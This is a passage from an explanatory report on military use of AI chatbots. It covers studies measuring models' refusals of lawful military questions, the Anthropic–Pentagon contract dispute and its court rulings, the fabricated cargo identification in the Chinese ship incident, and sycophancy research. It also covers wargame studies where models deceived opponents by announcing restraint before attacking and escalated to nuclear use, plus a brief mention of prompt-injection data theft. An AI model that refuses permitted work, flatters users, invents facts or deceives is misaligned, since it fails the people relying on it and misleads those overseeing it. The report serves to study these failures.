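A filter built for the public has no information about military users' orders or qualifications. The company set its blocking threshold for the general public, where a much smaller share of the people asking the same questions have a lawful reason.

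A vague reply about monitoring the patient may be worse than a refusal, because the medic could mistake it for a complete answer and not look elsewhere.

### What EdgeRunner AI measured

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 31 public models and three military ones refuse military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the 221 questions without help from AI, aiming for realistic, common ones that a model might treat as unsafe. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a separate model then classified the responses that contained them.

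The table gives results for some of the models. A deflection is a generic reply or a change of subject. A few responses fell into another category because the model lacked the information to answer.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
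| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with extended reasoning off, but only 16.6% with it on.

Further training on military material doesn't necessarily remove a model's refusals. EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b trained this way, refused 96.7% of the test questions, compared with 97.0% for the original.

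EdgeRunner AI makes military models that can run without an internet connection, according to Defense One (2026), so it benefits if commercial products look unsuitable. Its study recommends building military models from the ground up, which is close to what the company sells. But the study also reports that DeepSeek's general-purpose model answered more questions than EdgeRunner Medium. The company released one of its three question sets, but not the veterans', so outsiders can't easily judge how ordinary the veterans' questions are.

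The rates also don't measure how much military work the filters block, because the veterans picked questions they expected to cause trouble. If one request in a hundred resembled these questions, GPT-5.2 would refuse only about 1% of all requests for this reason. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the public models was a GenAI.mil version. With 221 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points, so the table can't reliably rank Claude, Gemini and Grok. The gap between those three and GPT-5.2 is much too large to be chance.

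A second study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about requests for help defending computer networks. It used 2,390 real examples from a US college cyber defence competition and found that models tend to refuse authorised defenders whose requests contain language similar to an attacker's.

### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

FitzGerald and colleagues also altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less. The version they favoured answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

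Raising the answer rate further lowered scores much more. A version that answered 93% of the questions scored 14% lower on average, with drops of 8% to 13% on three combat medicine tests and 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers compared its new mistakes with the original model's correct answers and found no clear pattern. This version's reasoning was as long as the original's but wrong more often.

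The altered model would answer more of the medic's questions about the painkiller, but with a greater chance of a wrong dose. A test that counts only refusals would show it as an improvement.

### Three limits and who can change them

If the department decides that the bomb-disposal technician should get his answer, what it has to change depends on which of three limits blocks that answer.

The first filter is the model's trained refusals, which are part of its weights. A system prompt that describes the users as soldiers may make the model more likely to answer, but only someone who can retrain or replace the model can remove its tendency to refuse.

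The operator can loosen or switch off its own filters without changing the model. FitzGerald and colleagues think such filters probably caused Claude's blank responses and could fairly easily be removed in a military deployment.

The contract's terms of use don't block any of the chatbot's answers. If the department breaks the terms and the company finds out, the company can complain, sue or end the contract.

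The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the training, monitoring and terms of use for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which the ordinary Claude terms restrict more tightly, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

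The court also describes a wrongful block outside the military. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's mission. Changing the contract wording alone would not have made the commercial version answer those prompts.

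### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

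The department objected to a supplier controlling how it used AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly depend on that during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on.

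Each side has a reasonable point about a different risk. Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and a use can be lawful even if the technology is not yet reliable enough for it. But a company does not answer to voters for how a war is fought, and the department can reasonably refuse to buy a product on those terms.

The department did much more than refuse to buy from Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

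### Two courts reach opposite results

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it concerns covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms.

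The government had also retreated from its technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. But the department and its contractors test each new version before they use it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

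On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. Both decisions can stand because the second law is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it covers manipulation by "any person", even without hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the department considered necessary. The test was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

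Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The courts also emphasised different limits. Lin noted that the terms of use were purely contractual, while the appeals court's majority focused on what Anthropic trains into the model. Trained refusals can interrupt military work, as the EdgeRunner study shows, but they are a poor reason to single out Anthropic, because OpenAI's public models refused far more of the veterans' questions. Claude Gov has no published refusal rates, and Lin's order records that, apart from the dispute over the terms, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

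Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argues in its petition that the majority's reading could turn almost any government contractor into a supply-chain risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

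For now, Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, and other federal agencies can use Claude. The department can still remove Claude from its own systems and exclude it from defence contracts.

### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The department's May agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now runs xAI's Grok) and others cover "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The department's announcement does not show whether any of the companies negotiated exceptions.

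OpenAI says its classified agreement has firm limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance, according to 0dev's *Pentagon Reportedly Requested OpenAI Model with 'Minimum Refusal Rate' for Military Commands*. If so, those limits sound close to the two Anthropic wanted. Amodei told his staff the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", but he leads a competitor and had just lost the department's business. The exact wording matters, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to a contract that already permits only lawful uses.

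The Intercept (2026) obtained OpenAI contract paperwork that goes beyond terms of use. It describes "Mission Models" for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", but doesn't specify which requests they should answer. According to 0dev's summary of the story, government lawyers first confirmed the document was a signed contract, but officials later backed away from that. Google's and xAI's agreements may have similar provisions, but the May announcement doesn't include that detail.

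A company's contract is therefore a poor guide to its model's behaviour. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about eleven times as many of the veterans' questions as GPT-5.2 did. The department could secure the right to use a chatbot for every lawful purpose and still find that it won't help the bomb-disposal technician.

### Looser filters, separate models and logged exceptions

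The department could loosen the filters for users whose identity and job it has verified. The technician could then ask about explosives, while a payroll clerk would keep the ordinary filter. A thief with only the technician's password would also get the looser filter, unless the system asked for the technician's identity card again before giving a sensitive answer. That check wouldn't stop a malicious technician, whose identity and job are genuine. Looser filters also don't help if the refusal comes from the model's training.

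A separate model with fewer trained refusals would solve that problem, but it is the riskiest choice if everyone can use it. On a platform with well over a million users, an attacker would need only one stolen account to reach a model that answers almost anything, and a malicious insider would already have access. The department could restrict the model to a small group or a classified network and keep a separate filter on its answers. FitzGerald and colleagues themselves want military models to keep any safety behaviour that doesn't obstruct a mission, and they call for strong security around such models.

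With logged exceptions, the filter blocks the medic's question, she gives a reason, and the software immediately releases the answer without requiring approval and sends a record to her unit. A thief using a stolen account could also invent a reason. A notice to the account's owner might expose the theft, but only after the thief had received the first answer. An insider would know that the record named him, and his supervisor would know whether the unit had an exercise that month, which an AI company could not know.

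The log helps only if someone reads it. If each soldier in a brigade of 4,000 requested two exceptions a month, reviewers would have about 360 to check every working day, so they would have to focus on the most dangerous subjects or on requests that don't fit the person's job. Claude Gov's monitor already does part of this, since it scores prompts without blocking them.

Filters matched to their jobs, plus a log, would probably be the best compromise for the technician, the medic and the officer, as long as the model itself doesn't refuse to answer. Commanders could keep the log, so nobody would have to call a company for permission, which was Michael's objection. This arrangement would not satisfy Anthropic, which meant its two restrictions to bind commanders too.

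## How does a chatbot's false answer reach a commander?

Even if a filter lets the medic's question about a painkiller through, the chatbot may give her the wrong dose. A false answer can do more damage when someone copies it into a document that other people trust. CNN reported in September 2026 that, during that spring's war with Iran, a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo, the mistake went into an intelligence report, and US forces prepared to board a Chinese vessel.

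### Why models make things up

A model generates probable tokens, and a false statement in the right form can be as probable as a true one. Suppose an analyst asks who owns a small cargo ship. The training text contained many sentences about ship ownership, so the model has learned the form of an answer, but the text may have named this ship's owner only once or never. The model can then generate a plausible but false company name in the same confident style as a well-known fact.

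Developers can train a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing always pays. They suggest that testers choose a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

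p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers and would serve an intelligence analyst much worse.

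### How often current models get facts wrong

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind but still make many on hard questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which models answer 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering without searching for information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which GenAI.mil received in April 2026, answered a little over half of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of declining, so more than a fifth of all its responses were wrong. When its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining.

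The questions are deliberately difficult, so an officer can't use these rates to estimate how often a summary of a travel policy will be wrong. The rates also measure the model without retrieval, which most military users have.

Retrieval helps because the model can copy the shipowner's name from a register instead of guessing it. But the software may fetch the entry for another ship with the same name, or an entry that is years out of date. The model may also misread the right entry, or combine two true passages into a false conclusion. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may still guess.

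Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured the benefit for legal research in *Hallucination-Free?*, first published in 2024. Commercial tools that searched collections of real cases and laws hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone. Those tools are now old, but newer models still make errors when working from a source. In late 2025 the company Vectara tested how faithfully models summarise a document they are given, and found unsupported statements in more than 10% of the summaries from several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made these errors even though everything they needed was in the context window. A citation makes such errors easier to find, but only if the reader opens the cited document.

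### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. It comes largely from training, because developers ask people to compare answers and reward the model for the kind they prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human raters sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate feedback.

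In intelligence work, the wording of a question can also mislead an analyst, even when the chatbot doesn't flatter him. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and strong steel alloys, have both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst who asks what a pump is for will probably get a list of industries. If he asks whether it could be part of a uranium enrichment plant, the chatbot can truthfully answer yes, then add details that make this use seem likely. He may then mistake his own suspicion, repeated in more detail, for evidence.

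### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Other outlets have retold it, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* has one of the fuller accounts. The events went roughly like this:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, which has its headquarters in Hawaii, had intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. A manifest is the list of a ship's cargo.
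2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
3. The system combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
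5. The report circulated across the military, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship.
6. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
7. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, who did not all describe every step. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

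That last remark is a judgement. A boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China, but nobody can know whether it would have led to fighting. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The retellings all draw on CNN, so they do not independently confirm the story.

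### What is still unknown about the incident

CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times reports that a former senior official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", which suggests a government tool could have made the same mistake as a public one. The use of secret signals intelligence points to a system with access to classified databases. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so nothing in the story shows that it was involved.

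No one has published what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how bad the chatbot's mistake was. It might have invented the nuclear components, or misread an ambiguous entry for a pump or a metal part, as a tired human analyst could also have done. CNN's sources call the error a hallucination, which fits either case, but a misreading would be harder for a better model to avoid. The analyst's questions are also unknown, so sycophancy is possible but unproven.

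The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not detect the error, but TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says this is unclear. TechRadar also notes that nobody has disclosed what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

One of CNN's sources said there had been other cases like this one. The public has no details of them, so it can't estimate how often AI errors get into intelligence reports.

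### How a guess becomes a finding

The analyst could see in the chat window that the claim about the cargo was a chatbot's answer to a particular question, but the officers who received the report could not. The Maritime Executive describes the report as formatted like any other, and Ynetnews points out that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Readers normally have good reason to trust a report in the standard format, because an analyst has had to weigh the evidence before filling it in, but AI can now produce the same format without that work.

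When AI was used the second time, it probably didn't check the first answer. When a user asks a model to turn notes into a report, the notes are in its context window, and the easiest way to complete the task is to keep their claims. The model may also remove a useful warning. If the first answer described the cargo as "possibly consistent with" nuclear components, the model might shorten that to a statement that the ship was carrying them. CNN's account doesn't include the wording of either version, so this is only one way the doubt could have disappeared.

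Once a report containing a chatbot's false claim circulates, other units may quote it in their own reports. An officer who finds the claim in three documents may think that three sources agree, although all of them go back to one chatbot. Intelligence services call this circular reporting. A chatbot that searches official reports could make the problem worse by finding the false one and citing it as evidence.

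The analyst could have caught the error first, and most easily, by opening the intelligence on the manifest, finding the entry for the cargo, and asking a specialist in nuclear materials what it meant. A second analyst could have caught it before the report went out by tracing each claim to an original source. US intelligence rules already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from their own judgement. If the report had named the chatbot as the source of the identification, every reader would have known what to check. Officials caught the mistake only after aircraft had taken off, and only because someone decided to look again.

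The rarity of nuclear smuggling was another reason to check the chatbot's answer. Even a chatbot that rarely errs can flag far more innocent ships than guilty ones, just as a content filter can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. An error rate that would be excellent for summarising emails is therefore far too high for boarding a ship without further evidence.

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons responded with a letter asking inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No check catches every error, so that demand cannot be met literally. The senators also attribute the report to Special Operations Command Pacific, but CNN reported that the command supplied the underlying intelligence. Officials told CNN that the military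 has no single set of rules for verifying AI output.

### Do people check what an AI tells them?

Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one source as saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." These are opinions, but experiments also show that people give AI advice too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias.

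Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. An army that gives its staff a short introduction to chatbots could therefore move some of them from caution to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may behave differently.

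In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 558 people. Participants briefly saw images of targets, had to remember which were enemies and which were civilians, and then decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot or other AI adviser then gave advice that was random, though participants didn't know this. They usually changed their minds when the adviser disagreed with them. Their first decisions were right about 70% of the time, and their final ones only about 50%.

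The experiment made over-reliance easy because participants saw each image for only a moment and couldn't look again. An analyst with a manifest on the desk can recheck it, but may not when short of time. The ship incident suggests that at least one analyst didn't look closely enough.

AI can also weaken review by giving reviewers more reports to check. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a month, of which 5 contain a serious error. A reviewer has time to open the sources and catches 4 of the errors, so one gets out. With AI, the office writes 400 reports a month at the same error rate, so 20 contain a serious error. The same reviewer now only has time to skim and catches 4 of the 20, so 16 get out.

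Ignoring AI also has drawbacks. Fortune (2024) described a project on illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which AI results far exceeded those of human analysis alone. The same article reported advice from within US intelligence to treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have a brilliant idea but whose stories need checking. That advice is sensible for brainstorming but hard to follow once the AI's output has become an official report.

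### The school in Minab

On 29 October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of chatbots. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that their letter gave three examples of AI misuse: the Chinese ship, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school, and Trump's reported conversation with Grok about Venezuela. The evidence for AI's part is weaker in the school strike and the Venezuela example than in the case of the ship.

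The strike hit a school in Minab in February 2026. Wilkinson puts the toll at 123 children. In March, Albergotti put the total at more than 150 in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and later reports count nearly 200 children and adults.

AI was probably involved in the wider campaign. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. But the reported cause of the Minab strike was old data. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked from Defense Intelligence Agency information that didn't show the school. According to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026, in Russian), CNN also reported that commanders had ignored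 a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date.

Old data would mislead a human planner just as easily, and the resulting error is not a hallucination. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people, not AI. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades, so the military may have had too few people to check it.

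AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Each may have received more time than that, because many people work on targets at once, but when targets arrive faster, there is less time to check each one unless the number of checkers grows too. Investigators have asked whether a person verified this target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

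The senators' letter mentions an "AI-targeting platform" that relied on outdated data. Raskin and Garcia ask whether the military killed children "based on the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", a question they say the public has a right to have answered. No published evidence shows that a chatbot chose the school or recommended the strike. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* reports that Pentagon officials said in June that the government version of Grok had helped with targeting during the Iran war, but it doesn't connect Grok with Minab.

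### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

The Venezuela claim comes from a TIME profile of Trump published on 1 October. An official who was present told the magazine that Trump spent hours questioning Grok during a private Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and suggested that many people would celebrate. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, celebrations followed, and officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious". Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME's sources were anonymous and that its article included no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI.

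Headlines soon went beyond this, such as Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). But TIME did not report that Grok recommended the capture, as Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro* points out. Daily Pakistan adds that the operation had reportedly been in preparation for much longer. The US was already attacking Venezuelan boats when Trump and Musk met. If the official's account is right, Trump asked a chatbot about the consequences of a military operation and liked the answer. How much the answer affected his decision is unknown.

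The forecast was easy to get right because Maduro was widely known to be unpopular, and in a country of tens of millions, some people were likely to celebrate. The part of the answer that TIME described also left out most of what a president would need to know, such as how the army would respond or who would govern next. A leader who credits a chatbot with genius after one easy success may check its answer to the next question less carefully, even if that question is harder.

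### Chatbots in simulated wars

Researchers have also tested what models do when they make the decisions in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, simulated eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the results. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

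All five models sometimes escalated, even in the calm situation, and their escalation was hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

It also had no human players, which made it hard to tell whether people would have done any better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In that study, 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the US and China in teams, and OpenAI models simulated such teams in the same scenario. People and models chose broadly similar actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model and the setup of the simulation. When a model simulated a discussion between team members, the simulated members agreed far too easily.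 The models' choices also did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A staff that used such a model to predict an opponent's behaviour could therefore get much the same prediction for very different opponents.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

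At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also misled each other, for instance by announcing restraint before attacking. GPT-5.2 was fairly cautious in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline.

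The 95% comes from a game, so it is not the chance that a chatbot would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Nuclear weapons were among the options and nobody was at risk, and the models' training text includes many thrillers and strategy books in which crises get worse. If the side with less territory loses at the deadline, a desperate attack can also be the best move in the game, even though a real leader would have cities to protect and could keep talking the next day. Payne had no human players for comparison, and the sample was small, with only 21 games, all from the same three models and a small set of scenarios.

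Armed forces are also more likely to use a chatbot as an adviser than as a leader. A model that plays a president has to choose an action every turn, while one that helps a staff officer can list several options and let people decide. Leaving the decision to people removes some of the danger, but the experiments on drone strikes and aircraft suggest that they may still follow bad advice.

The studies are more useful as evidence of how easily a model's choices change. In Lamparth's study, the advice depended on the model and on how the researchers posed the task. In Payne's, a deadline made a cautious model aggressive. A planner who asks one chatbot once for the best response to a crisis won't see this variation. If he asks several models, with and without the deadline in the question, and gets conflicting recommendations, he will at least know that he can't rely on any one of them.

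## How does sensitive information leak through a chatbot?

True information can also do damage if a chatbot passes it to the wrong people. An attacker can steal it with hidden instructions, as EchoLeak showed, but many leaks don't involve hidden instructions. Staff paste documents into public chatbots or share a conversation more widely than they meant to, and companies leave stored conversations open to the internet. Inside an organisation, a chatbot can find files that a user has no need to see, or combine harmless records to reveal something secret. Hosting a military chatbot separately prevents only some of these leaks.

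### Pasting work into a public chatbot

When an employee pastes a document into a public chatbot, the company that runs it receives a copy. The employer can't easily find out what that company has kept and may not be able to get it deleted. Samsung had this problem in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2023), citing Korean media, described one employee who uploaded confidential source code while trying to fix a database, and another who uploaded an entire meeting to have the chatbot write minutes.

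Samsung first limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English, according to Dark Reading. A password or a few lines of secret code would still fit within that limit, though the transcript of a meeting would not. The company then temporarily banned chatbots. TechRadar's *Samsung bans ChatGPT use after employee leak* reports that Samsung was worried about data on outside servers, where it couldn't easily see what staff had revealed or delete it.

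The US Space Force paused its staff's use of generative AI in a memo dated 29 September 2023. The reason was "data aggregation risks", according to Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* (2023). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, the memo barred staff from putting government data into these tools without approval, and a spokesperson called it a "temporary, strategic pause".

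A more recent case involved the acting head of CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks. On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to public ChatGPT the previous summer. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* cites four officials who said the uploads set off security alerts and led to a Department of Homeland Security review. According to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA replied that it blocks ChatGPT by default and that Gottumukkala had last used it in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception.

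The alerts worked, but they couldn't retrieve the documents. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to request a list of the documents and ask whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove them.

An employer can block public chatbots on its network and install data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material and stops staff or programs from sending it. Such software can easily recognise a social security number, which has a fixed format, but it may miss a paragraph about a convoy's route, which looks much like any other paragraph.

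Blocking also fails when an approved app adds a chatbot. A security executive told MeriTalk about a hospitality company that had approved WhatsApp but not the AI that Meta had added to it. Human resources staff there uploaded sensitive records through the app.

### Shared conversations in search results

A chatbot's share button turns a conversation into a web page, so that a user can send someone the link. Search engines may then list the page unless the company prevents it.

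In summer 2025 the magazine Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had agreed to this in a pop-up window that OpenAI at first called "sufficiently clear". But some may have thought they were only making a link for friends, according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025). The conversations didn't directly identify the users, but several contained details that could help someone work out who they were.

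OpenAI soon withdrew the feature because it made accidental sharing too easy, and began asking search engines to remove the pages. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) treats the episode as evidence that privacy settings are difficult to design.

The same thing happened to Grok later in August, on a larger scale. Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok conversations on Google, and the BBC found nearly 300,000. According to the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*, users had pressed a share button, seemingly without knowing it would make their conversations searchable. Some had asked detailed medical questions, and one had asked for a secure password.

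The company can fix this by telling search engines not to list shared pages, or by making readers sign in. It should do so before anyone shares a conversation, because deleting a page later doesn't delete copies other people have made.

On a military platform, requiring readers to sign in before opening a shared conversation would keep search engines out. But if any signed-in user can open the link, everyone on the platform could read a conversation about one sergeant's disciplinary case. Links that open only for named colleagues would be safer.

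### Open databases

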